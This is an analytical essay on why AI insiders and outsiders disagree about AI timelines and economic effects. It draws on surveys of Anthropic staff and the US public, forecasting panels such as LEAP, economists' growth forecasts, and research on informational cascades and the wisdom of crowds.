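In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance systems, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that confidence in a technology does not simply increase with closeness to it. He later summarized this pattern in a short chapter, *The Certainty Trough* (1998).

The people who make a technology tend to be fairly unsure about it, because they know what can go wrong and how much judgment goes into the tests. Committed users one step away, such as those who manage or command a missile programme, see the results but few of the problems, and they are the most certain. People further away, who distrust the whole institution or prefer a rival technology, are also doubtful. The trough is the dip in the middle of a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology.

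In AI, the people in the trough might be investors, start-up founders and enthusiasts who use the models constantly but have never trained one. Karpathy fits this pattern, since he has built such systems and gave a much later date for AGI than the one he attributed to guests at San Francisco house parties. Anthropic's staff fit less well, because they work at a leading company and most of them expect extraordinary results by 2030. But many people at an AI company don't train models, and those who do also use them all day, so they are both makers and committed users. Trusting an existing missile is also rather different from predicting when someone will build AGI.

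People's expertise also depends on what they work closely with. A researcher who trains a medical model works closely with the model but is at least one step away from the hospital ward. Narayanan suggests that people who have tried to deploy AI without much success may know something about its practical limits that the industry doesn't. If so, the researcher may have the right doubts about next year's model but still be too sure about what doctors will do with it.

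### If AI speeds up its own adoption

The most serious objection to the comparison with electricity is that a capable enough AI might help firms adopt it, whereas electricity couldn't redesign a factory. The AI might connect itself to a firm's old software, train the staff and draft the application to the regulator. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes the belief that superintelligence will transform society by "obliterating downstream bottlenecks", and says that many AI chief executives hold it.

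According to theahura, the dispute depends entirely on whether AI will be able to do everything people can, including managing other AIs. If it can, new companies could run on AI from the start, without waiting for old ones to reorganise. On this view, a developer could teach AI almost any job by paying enough people to record themselves at work and training on the recordings.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside the AI, so a better model won't remove them. Clinical trials, for example, often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. But Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan ask whether computer simulations or different regulations could make drug testing faster, so they don't treat these delays as fixed. The speed of diffusion therefore depends partly on political choices, which are hard to predict from either technical expertise or historical precedent.

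In the debate with Narayanan, Cotra argued that AI could have very large effects somewhere while its average use was still low. Replacing the last human worker could take a very long time, because fields such as medicine and law are slow to change, but the first drastic effects could come before the slowest sectors change. Regulation also won't hold back harmful or illegal uses the way it holds back useful ones. I find this convincing as a warning against relying on averages, though it doesn't show that drastic effects will come soon.

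Narayanan said he would change his mind, and that it would be "a big shift" for him, if a general-purpose assistant that could send emails and book flights worked well enough in 2025 or 2026 that people wanted to use it. In his July 2026 keynote, he still considered the framework very consistent with the evidence so far.

### Reasoning from code to other work

Much of what insiders see firsthand is AI writing code, which is unusually easy for AI to learn because a computer can check at once whether a program passes its tests, and a mistake usually does little harm before release. Mistakes in legal advice and medical treatment are often harder to detect and can hurt people. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, played chess against itself and within hours could beat any human, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers couldn't let them learn through crashes.

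This means insiders might overestimate AI's capabilities as well as its spread. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. An engineer used to seeing the same agents fix software might well have expected better papers.

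Cotra answered that skills may transfer. Practice on millions of games and coding problems might make a system so quick to learn that it needs only 10,000 examples of real legal work instead of 10 million. Narayanan agreed that strong transfer from games to open-ended work would count against his view. The people training the models will probably be the first to know if this happens, so in this case inside information could improve forecasts about other professions too.

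### Who should be right about what

These arguments lead to different predictions about where insiders will do well.

| Forecast | If insiders simply see change early | If they know the technology but not its spread |
|---|---|---|
| What models will do next year | Insiders are closest, and outsiders expect too little | Insiders are closest |
| How well AI will do at work that is hard to check | Insiders are closest | Insiders expect too much if they reason from coding |
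| How soon firms will use AI heavily | Insiders are closest, and outsiders expect too little | Insiders expect it too early, and people who deploy AI do better |
| Effects on jobs and growth | Insiders are closest | Insiders expect them too early, perhaps by decades |

Forecasts of adoption and economic effects would test the two views much better than forecasts of next year's models, which should be good under either view. If MacKenzie's pattern holds, enthusiastic users and investors should also be more confident in their timelines than the engineers who train the models.

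Narayanan and Kapoor's view is hard to test in some respects. They decline to describe the world of 2035, and they say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their argument, because it concerns what happens after invention. People can measure slow adoption, but a few more years of it would also fit Cotra's fear that change will build up inside the companies first. It would therefore be stronger evidence against insiders who predicted rapid adoption by now than against those who expect it to come late and all at once.

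## How far insiders, economists, forecasters and the public disagree

Insiders and outsiders give very different answers to some questions about AI and almost the same answers to others, even on a subject as large as US economic growth. Anthropic's survey found some of the widest gaps.

### Anthropic's staff and the American public

In August 2026, Sacher and colleagues put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean account of their report, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed the adults online, while Anthropic polled staff from all its departments. In one set of questions, the researchers asked when AI would be able to match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing a routine email to making a Nobel-level discovery, whether or not anyone would use it for them.

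The two groups rate today's AI about equally but disagree about how fast it will improve. The gap is widest on whether AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, which 39 percent of adults and 91 percent of staff expect. Since the groups agree about the present, the gap can't be due to the public not knowing what current models do. The staff may know more about the models that come next, or they may just expect the recent trend to continue.

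Expectations about people's own work also differ widely. Employed adults think on average that AI will be able to do 28 percent of their work hours by 2030, while Anthropic's staff think 75 percent. More than half of the staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of US workers. Both groups could be right, because their jobs are so different. AI might be able to do 80 percent of a programmer's work but only 5 percent of a roofer's.

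In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues infer that the two groups have similar theories of the labour market and differ mainly in their experience of what AI can do. If so, insiders who generalise from their own jobs may overestimate unemployment, and the roofer may underestimate it.

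### From answers to economic growth

The researchers also worked out what each person's answers implied for US economic growth in 2030. They used Anthropic's economic model, which the company had released in September with an interactive tool. According to NPR's *A new Anthropic model* (2026), the results depend on how capable AI is, how quickly firms adopt it, whether it supports or replaces workers, and whether displaced workers find new jobs. In the tool's mildest scenario, growth rises a little and workers hardly notice. In the most extreme, nearly 14 percent of workers lose their jobs to AI, and fewer than half of them find new ones.

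The median adult's answers implied economic growth of 5.4 percent a year, which would double the economy in about 13 years. The median employee's answers implied 17.1 percent a year, which would double it in less than four and a half.

Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to this difference. Among adults who use AI at work, 26 percent say that a task takes them a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59 percent of Anthropic's staff. Differences like this compound when someone also expects AI to help with more of the job. A simple calculation, much cruder than Anthropic's model, shows how:

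| Share of work hours AI helps with | Time those tasks take with AI | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | Half as long | 1.16 times as much |
| 28% | A quarter as long | 1.27 times as much |
| 75% | Half as long | 1.60 times as much |
| 75% | A quarter as long | 2.29 times as much |

Someone optimistic on both counts arrives at a gain of 129 percent, about eight times the gain in the first row. A model that combines five such beliefs can therefore turn moderate differences of opinion into very large differences in predicted growth.

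The survey has other weaknesses. Morning Consult's panel members signed up to answer surveys online, and Sacher and colleagues acknowledge that weighting by age, income and other characteristics may not make the panel fully representative. Depending on the question, 12 to 21 percent of the adults chose "don't know", and the researchers left those answers out. The staff had no such option, though they could skip questions. The staff poll was unweighted, and its respondents all work for one company, whose employees may expect more from AI than people elsewhere in the industry. Only 3,259 adults and 1,093 staff answered enough questions about 2030 for the growth calculation.

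The public's answers seem stable. Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults the same questions in September, and the implied growth rate was 5.6 percent. The biggest change was a rise from 39 to 44 percent in the share who expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. But the repeat used the same kind of panel and the same model, so it would also reproduce any error that came from either.

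### Five groups with the same growth forecast

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people directly for forecasts of growth, employment and inequality, and found no such gulf. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title lists 69 economists, 52 experts from the AI industry and AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026.

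The researchers counted industry and policy experts as separate groups, making five groups in all. The median forecast in each was 2.5 percent growth a year. That is above the typical official and private forecasts, which are about 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run, but far below 17.1 percent.

These people expected AI to keep improving. The researchers described three levels that AI might reach by 2030 and asked how likely each was. In the slow scenario, AI can write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student and handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap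 and reliable as a person.

| Group | Average probability of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 |
|---|---|
| AI industry and policy experts | 62% |
| Economists | 61% |
| General public | 59% |
| Superforecasters | 55% |

The groups were also within seven points of each other on the technology, and the economists' average was almost identical to the AI experts'.

### Why economists expect modest growth

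In their written explanations, economists often cited the slow payoff from earlier technologies, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. Some also thought the gains from AI would be uneven, with human labour still holding back parts of the economy. Others said an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and political instability would offset some of those gains.

Another group of reasons concerned physical limits. Power plants, data centres, chip supplies and robot factories all take years to build. This argument is stronger for 2030 than for 2050, because the later date leaves many more years to build them. Some economists also noted that no developed economy has ever sustained growth above 10 percent, but this will not be very persuasive to anyone who thinks AI is unlike earlier technologies.

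The forecasts for the rapid scenario show what economists think would happen if the insiders were right about the technology. On average, the economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance. If it happened, the median economist expected growth of 3.5 percent a year, only one point more than otherwise. The United States last had a decade of growth above that rate in 1992–2001. A 14 percent chance of one extra point adds only about a seventh of a point to an average forecast, so economists can take rapid progress seriously and still forecast 2.5 percent.

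By the institute's calculation, one extra percentage point of annual growth would make the US economy 25 percent larger in 2050. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050. AI would be responsible for about half of the decline, or 10 million jobs. The richest tenth of households would own 80 percent of the country's wealth, a share they last held in 1939.

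The economists were much less sure about growth in this world than in the expected one. They gave growth in 2050 an 80 percent chance of falling between 1.0 and 7.0 percent. Even the top of that range is less than half of what the Anthropic staff's answers imply for 2030. So most economists would probably still disagree with the staff about growth even if they accepted all the staff's forecasts about the technology.

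The fifth of survey respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 tended to argue that AI would produce major scientific breakthroughs that would far outweigh the obstacles. Economists with lower forecasts also thought AI could add most to growth through science, so the two groups differ mainly on how much it would add and how soon.

### Disagreement about pace and about effects

Two people can give different growth forecasts because they disagree about how fast AI will improve, or because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy. In this hypothetical example, all four forecasters expect 2 percent growth if AI progress isn't rapid:

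| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if it is rapid | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 4% | 2.8% |
| Ben | 10% | 4% | 2.2% |
| Carla | 20% | 8% | 3.2% |
| Dev | 20% | 3% | 2.2% |

Ana and Ben disagree only about the pace of AI, so a new model that settled that question would end their disagreement. It would not reduce the disagreement between Carla and Dev, who already agree about the pace and differ over something else.

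Karger and colleagues used this idea to break down their experts' disagreement about the long run, and most of it was like Carla and Dev's. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that invention and diffusion are separate. It also means that early access to next year's model would settle less of the dispute than people at AI companies might expect.

The researchers also found that forecasts varied much less between groups than within them. Being an economist is therefore a weak predictor of someone's growth forecast and a better predictor of their politics. Economists and the public had the same median growth forecast, but only 13.7 percent of economists supported a government job guarantee as a response to AI, compared with 57.1 percent of the public.

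### Why the two studies seem to conflict

Surveys of the public also differ from each other. The median member of the public in Karger and colleagues' survey forecast 2.5 percent growth, while the median adult in Sacher and colleagues' survey gave answers that imply 5.4 percent. Neither person works at an AI company, so a social bubble in San Francisco can't explain why the second figure is more than twice the first.

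Much of that difference probably comes from how the researchers asked. People asked for a growth rate may start from the usual rate of about 2 percent and adjust it slightly, while people asked how much time AI saves on a task don't have to think about ageing populations or power plants. Neither method is obviously better, because the direct answer may stick too closely to the past and the calculated one leaves out any obstacle that isn't in the model or the questions. If someone asked Anthropic's staff directly for the growth rate, many might give a figure well below 17.1 percent.

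Even so, the method can't explain why Anthropic's staff differ so much from the public, because the researchers put both groups' answers through the same model. Whom each study reached matters more here. Karger and colleagues sent roughly 2,000 invitations to people at leading AI companies and well-funded start-ups, but only 27 industry professionals ended up in the sample. People who find time for a long survey about the economy may not be typical of their colleagues. The group's median could also be 2.5 percent even if a third of the 27 expected explosive growth.

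Timing may also explain part of the gap, since Anthropic's survey came six to ten months later and AI improved quickly in between. But when LEAP asked the same people one of its questions again after nine months, their views had shifted only modestly. It seems unlikely that AI industry professionals as a whole went from expecting 2.5 percent growth to 17.1 percent in less than a year.

The two surveys are therefore compatible. Anthropic's staff may expect much more from AI than other people do, while the wider group of AI professionals expects roughly the same growth as economists. Researchers could test this by asking staff at several leading companies for a growth forecast directly and also putting their answers through the model.

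### Experts, superforecasters and the public in LEAP

LEAP allows a broader comparison because it asks the same groups about many subjects and will continue through 2028. It has 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its full report, describes the panel's purpose as finding out what people believe and why. In the first three waves, panellists wrote 1.7 million words of explanation.

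In those waves the public's median forecast was for less AI progress than the experts' in 71 percent of comparisons and for more in 21 percent. *Introducing LEAP* gives these examples:

| Forecast | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| US rideshare trips in self-driving vehicles by the end of 2030 | 20% | 12% |
| Sales of newly approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040 | 25% | 15% |
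| Chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity or cars by 2040 | 63% | 43% |

These gaps are consistent but not huge, and the groups overlap a lot. A randomly chosen expert was only 16 percent more likely than chance to expect faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public. The experts disagree with each other just as sharply. When asked for the chance that by 2040 AI will substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, a quarter of them said 81 percent or more, and another quarter said 30 percent or less.

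The researchers also compared computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy experts, and found almost no differences between them. Of 408 comparisons, 32 were statistically significant, when about 20 would be expected by chance alone. This is evidence against the stereotype that engineers are bullish and economists are sceptical. But some of the groups had only about 70 people, so the tests would often miss differences smaller than about half a standard deviation. The results also provide little evidence about people at the leading companies, because few of the panel's members work there.

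Some heads of those companies have forecast more drastic change than the median LEAP expert, who expected white-collar employment to keep growing. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. That May, he said AI could raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Elon Musk agreed with a social media user who wrote that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, forecasting AGI in five to ten years. Comparing these remarks with the LEAP forecast may exaggerate the gap, because the leaders spoke publicly in their own words and people tend to repeat the boldest remarks.

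Small differences in wording can mislead here too. The institute first reported that experts gave a 23 percent chance to very rapid AI progress by 2030. Readers pointed out that the survey had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match. That share differs from the scenario's probability, just as a candidate's expected share of the vote differs from the candidate's chance of winning. The institute corrected the report.

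### Superforecasters move towards the experts

The split between insiders and outsiders is less clear in the eighth wave, from April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that superforecasters, most of whom do not work in AI, now expect some milestones earlier than the experts do.

One question used a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of the longest software tasks that AI can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. When the survey began, the estimate was an hour and a half.

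| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest tasks by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which AI manages 8-hour tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The three groups almost agree about the end of 2026, but the public's date for eight-hour tasks is seven years later than the experts'. If AI did go from an hour and a half to three hours in about eight months and kept doubling at that pace, it would reach eight hours around the end of 2027. All three groups therefore seem to expect a slowdown, and the public expects by far the sharpest one. (A model passed three hours before the survey had even closed.)

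The institute also asked about AGI, which it defined as a system that outperforms a professional in the top 10 percent at nearly all the desk work in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Both dates would seem very late to people at an AI company that expects a similar system within a few years.

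The wave also repeated a mid-2025 question about how important AI will be by 2040 compared with earlier technologies. It used a ten-point scale on which credit cards score 7 and electricity scores 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters closed about half their gap with the experts, while the public fell slightly further behind.

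Superforecasters are supposed to be good at changing their minds when the evidence changes, so their agreement with AI experts is some evidence that the experts had noticed something real. But superforecasters on a panel about AI may also read what the experts write and come to share their assumptions, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

### Whether AI will do good

People who agree about how powerful AI will become can still disagree about whether to welcome it. Pew Research Center's 2025 report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* draws on surveys of 5,410 US adults, conducted in August 2024, and a separate group of AI experts. Among the experts, 56 percent expected AI to have a good effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. The experts were also far more positive about AI's effect on jobs.

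Pew Research Center found that both groups want more personal control over AI and fear that government oversight will be too lax. Among the experts, men were more optimistic than women. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed the findings in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Many Americans are willing to let AI help with daily chores, but they fear that it will weaken basic human abilities and that nobody can really control it.

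LEAP's eighth wave included a similar question about the next 20 years. A positive effect was expected by 57.5 percent of experts, almost the same share as in Pew's survey, and by 69.8 percent of superforecasters. Among the public, 42.0 percent expected one, far more than the 17 percent in Pew's survey. The gap between experts and the public was about 15 points in LEAP's survey and 39 in Pew's.

The public's mood doesn't seem to have improved enough to explain this. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) cites newer Pew research in which more than half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. A likelier reason is that LEAP's public sample consists largely of especially engaged participants from earlier research. The institute weights them to match the US population, but weighting by age or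 education can't remove differences in opinion between keen survey-takers and everyone else. Different answer options may also be part of the reason. Either way, LEAP probably understates how much experts and ordinary Americans differ, at least in their attitudes to AI.

Attitudes are also a poor guide to forecasts. In an October poll of more than 7,300 US adults, respondents expected AI to make the economy grow but not to create jobs (Berkowitz, 2026, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*). Their overall sentiment was 42 on a scale from 0 to 100, more negative than positive. Someone who dislikes AI because they don't expect it to create jobs may expect as much change from it as an enthusiast does.

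Experts and the public agree on some of the harms they expect from AI. In LEAP's eighth wave, about two thirds of each group expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with half of the superforecasters.

One company leader, Amodei, is much gloomier than the experts about the worst outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that he has put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25 percent. LEAP's experts gave a 2 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. In the ninth wave, described in the Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of the world's population, a lower bar than extinction. If Amodei's circle has influenced his forecast, it has led him to expect larger effects from AI in general, including more harm.

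## Whether talking mainly to each other makes a group's forecasts worse

When most people in a circle expect AGI soon, some of them may have adopted that view from the others. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence that AGI is near. Under some conditions, copying can also lead a whole group to the wrong answer.

### How sensible people come to ignore their own evidence

The economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* that people can make a mistake by copying each other, even if they have no wish to fit in. An informational cascade begins when someone's best choice is to follow the people before them, regardless of their own evidence.

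In their simplest model, people take turns making a yes-or-no choice. Suppose that engineers are deciding whether to leave their jobs and join AGI companies. Joining is the right choice only if AGI is near, which at the start has a 50 percent chance of being true. Each engineer has a private hint, perhaps from trying out a new model, that is right 75 percent of the time. Engineers can see what earlier engineers chose, but not their hints.

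Mia goes first. Her hint is that AGI is near, so she joins. Omar can infer her hint from her choice. If his own hint agrees, he joins too. If it doesn't, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose he joins. Ruth goes next, and her hint is that AGI is far off. But Mia's hint was that AGI is near, and Omar's probably was too, so Ruth puts the chance that AGI is near at 58 percent and joins against her own evidence.

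The fourth engineer sees that three people have joined but learns nothing from Ruth, who would have joined whatever her hint was. So he is in the same position she was and makes the same choice, as does everyone after him. A thousand engineers may join because of two hints, or even one hint and a coin toss.

None of the engineers reasoned badly, but the group used very little of what its members knew. With hints this accurate, a long queue settles on the right choice about 81 percent of the time, little better than the 75 percent one engineer would manage alone. If a hundred engineers had shared their hints and gone with the majority, they would almost never have been wrong.

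If engineers decide in turn and the best-informed one goes first, everyone else copies that engineer, even if the difference in knowledge is slight. Later engineers would do better if the first knew slightly less than they did, because the second would then act on their own information and the others could learn from it. A respected researcher who makes an early and very public move could therefore do a circle more harm than an obscure researcher who is no more competent.

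Cascades are also fragile because they rest on so little evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much it helps if evidence occasionally becomes public, even when each new item is no more reliable than a single private hint. An average of one item per thousand people raises the chance of ending up in the right cascade from 81 to 86 percent, and ten items raise it to 98 percent. AI companies release new models every few weeks, so a false belief about next year's models probably wouldn't last long, but a release is much weaker evidence about whether AGI will arrive by 2040.

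The cascade model fits career moves better than it fits forecasts. People who argue about timelines usually give some reasons, and a date reveals more about what someone knows than a choice of whether to join. If one person says 2034 in a room where everyone else says 2030, the others learn that this person's evidence points later. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite the economist Lee's result that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, their behaviour generally converges on the right one. A cascade is therefore more likely with a belief that people simply accept or reject, such as "AGI is coming soon", than with a precise date.

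### How many separate opinions a circle holds

Even without a cascade, people who rely on the same sources tend to make the same mistakes. The average of many forecasts is usually better than a single forecast because some people are too early and others too late, but averaging can't remove an error that everybody shares.

Statisticians have a simple way to express this. Suppose that n forecasters are equally accurate, and that r is the average correlation between their errors. If r is 0, one person's error is no guide to another's, and if r is 1, they all make the same error. When each forecast has an error variance of σ², the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent forecasts would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

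m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Forecasters | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

If the errors in people's forecasts have a correlation of 0.3 with each other, the average of 100 forecasts is about as accurate as the average of three independent ones. Asking another 900 people from the same circle adds almost no accuracy, because the equivalent number of independent forecasts can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is about 3.3 here.

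If each person's date for AGI is typically off by ten years, averaging a hundred independent dates would cut the typical error to one year. If the hundred people were insiders whose errors had a correlation of 0.3, it would still be about five and a half years. The average of four independent outsiders, each as accurate as an insider, would be more accurate than that. But if the typical insider's error were only half the typical outsider's, the hundred insiders' average would be about as accurate as that of 13 independent outsiders. Correlated errors are a reason to give less weight to the number of insiders who agree, but how accurate each insider is remains a separate question.

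Nobody knows the value of r for AGI timelines, since measuring it would require many such forecasts with known outcomes. A high value wouldn't prove that a social bubble caused it, because two researchers who have never met may make the same mistake after reading the same papers. Open disagreement doesn't show that r is low. With a correlation of 0.3 and errors of the size above, members of a circle could easily give dates 20 years apart while the circle as a whole was five years too early.

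### What happens when people see each other's estimates

The best-known experiment on this mechanism supports the view that talking mainly to each other makes a group's forecasts worse. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Each student sat alone at a computer, answered every question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between rounds, they saw the group's average on two of the questions, everyone's answers on another two, and nothing on the remaining two.

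After students saw other people's answers, their own answers became more similar, but the group's overall estimate didn't become significantly more accurate. In a ranking of the 12 answers, the true value also fell about one place further from the middle. The students nevertheless became more confident. An official who consulted the group would have heard more agreement and confidence but would have been no better informed.

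That does not mean the individual students got worse. The squared error of a group's average always equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their answers. Suppose one person expects AGI in 2030 and another in 2046, and it arrives in 2040. Their squared errors are 100 and 36, which average 68. Each forecast is eight years from their average of 2038, so the variance is 64, and the squared error of the average is 68 − 64 = 4. If they talk and both settle on 2038, each of them becomes far more accurate, but the accuracy of their average doesn't change.

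The same thing seems to have happened in Zurich. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, cites a reanalysis of the students' answers that found individual errors fell. Becker also estimates that an experiment of that size would miss a real improvement in the group's accuracy more than half the time. So someone who can consult only one insider may be better off if that insider talks to colleagues, while someone who counts how many insiders agree is in more danger of being misled.

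Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola ran a larger experiment in 2017, with 1,360 people recruited online. Participants estimated things like the calories in a plate of food or the number of sweets in a jar, then revised their estimates twice. Most belonged to networks of 40, in which each person saw the average estimate of the people they were linked to. In half of these networks everyone had the same number of links, and in the other half one randomly chosen person had far more links than anyone else. A control group revised its answers without seeing anybody else's.

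| Group | Spread of estimates | Error of the group's average |
|---|---|---|
| Equal links | Fell 43% | Fell 10% |
| One dominant person | Fell 42% | No reliable change |
| No contact | Fell 3% | No significant change |

Opinions narrowed by almost the same amount in both kinds of network, so the degree of agreement did not show whether the group had learned anything. In networks where everyone had the same number of links, the typical individual's error fell by 23 percent, compared with 3 percent in the control group. According to Becker, the group averages improved because people whose first estimates were accurate tended to revise them less, and so pulled the others towards the truth.

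In networks with a dominant person, the group's estimates moved towards that person's. On questions where the dominant person's first estimate moved the group towards the truth, the average estimate's error fell by 43 percent, and where it moved the group away, the error rose by 19 percent. *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks* (2022), a mathematical paper, similarly concludes that, for networks in general, influence improves a group's accuracy if the more accurate members have more power over the outcome and harms it if they have less.

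Some of the most influential people in AI became prominent because they were right about neural networks when most of their colleagues were wrong, and listening to them may improve a group's forecasts. Others are prominent because they run companies and give many interviews, which is a much weaker reason to trust the dates they predict.

Groups don't always forecast better without dominant voices. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that no group structure was best in every case. When a few people's first guesses are far too high, they distort a simple average, and the group can do better by following one person, who is unlikely to be one of those few. AGI timelines may well fit this pattern, since most forecasters expect AGI within decades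 and a few expect it centuries from now.

### Groups that agree before they talk

In all these experiments, people of mixed opinions met as strangers, whereas the guests at an AI house party already hold similar views. A 2019 experiment by Becker, Ethan Porter and Centola came closer to that situation by having Democrats exchange estimates only with Democrats, and Republicans only with Republicans. The questions were factual but politically charged, including one about unemployment, according to George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think*.

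According to the research group's summary of *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, both sides became more accurate and moved closer together, although they had no contact with each other. Many theories of polarisation imply that each side should have become more extreme. Even in a one-sided group, some people start nearer the truth than others, and they can pull the rest towards it if they are slower to change their minds.

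This is the best experimental evidence against the idea that an echo chamber must make its members' beliefs worse. Becker adds the important condition that the participants had a motive to be accurate. People at a party may care more about being interesting or keeping their friends.

### How far quizzes resemble forecasts about AI

The students answered questions about known facts, such as murders in Switzerland, and learned the correct answers minutes later, but nobody can look up the year of AGI. Lorenz and colleagues presume that herding is even stronger where no correct answer exists yet, and they suggest studying predictions about climate change and elections. To keep the experiment clean, they also left out group pressure and deference to authority, which are common in real social circles.

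The helpful habit that Becker found may not carry over to AGI forecasts either, because it requires people who are nearly right to hold on to their views more firmly than people who are badly wrong. Someone who has counted sweets in jars before has some idea of how good they are at it, but nobody has had feedback on forecasts of AGI. MacKenzie's certainty trough suggests that the most confident people may be committed users who see few of the problems. If those people change their minds least, they will make the group's forecasts less accurate.

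Becker warns that discussion may affect yes-or-no beliefs differently from numerical estimates. On yes-or-no questions, more confident people seem to be more accurate only when the majority is already right, so discussion could strengthen a majority's mistake. A circle that debates whether AGI will come by 2030 may therefore be more likely to reinforce its own mistakes than one whose members compare the dates they predict.

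Discussion also can't correct an error that everyone brings to it. Suppose that optimists are more likely to join the field, as the selection argument holds, and that a circle's members start with dates between 2028 and 2036, for an average of 2032. If AGI arrives in 2045, their average is 13 years too early, and it is still 13 years too early if they talk until everyone says 2032. But an outsider would no longer see the forecasts of 2036, which might have raised doubts about the earlier dates.

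Some evidence comes from tasks closer to forecasting. In another of Becker's experiments, people predicted financial outcomes before and after seeing their peers' predictions, and the exchange cut individual error by 25 percent. In the Delphi method, used since the 1960s, experts give estimates separately, see each other's answers through an intermediary, and then revise their own. This has generally produced better estimates than asking experts once, though results vary. But many of the studies gave only the interacting experts a chance to revise, so some of the benefit may have come from reconsidering their answers.

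The experiments give little support to the idea that talk alone pushes a group's forecasts in one direction, and more to the narrower worry that talk makes a group look more certain than its evidence justifies. A consistent bias towards early dates would need another cause, such as optimists joining more often, doubters leaving, or a few influential people expecting AGI too soon.

### What happens among people who forecast AI

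No published study appears to have tested directly whether friendships, a move to San Francisco or deference to well-known researchers changes anyone's AI timeline, so the evidence is indirect. In a simple test, researchers could ask AI engineers for their timelines, show a random half of them their colleagues' average, and ask everyone again a month later. This would measure how much the engineers follow each other, but not whether doing so makes their forecasts less accurate.

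The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 is the closest thing to a long debate under controlled conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other risks for four months. They worked in teams, explained their forecasts in writing, and could win prizes for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. If insiders and outsiders disagree mainly because they never talk to each other, their forecasts should have moved closer together during the tournament.

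Superforecasters and experts still disagreed about AI at the end of the XPT forecasting tournament. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that the two groups disagreed on most subjects and that the gap was largest on AI. One question asked when a single system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and quickly learn an old Atari game. The superforecasters' final median date was 2060, and the AI experts' was 2046.

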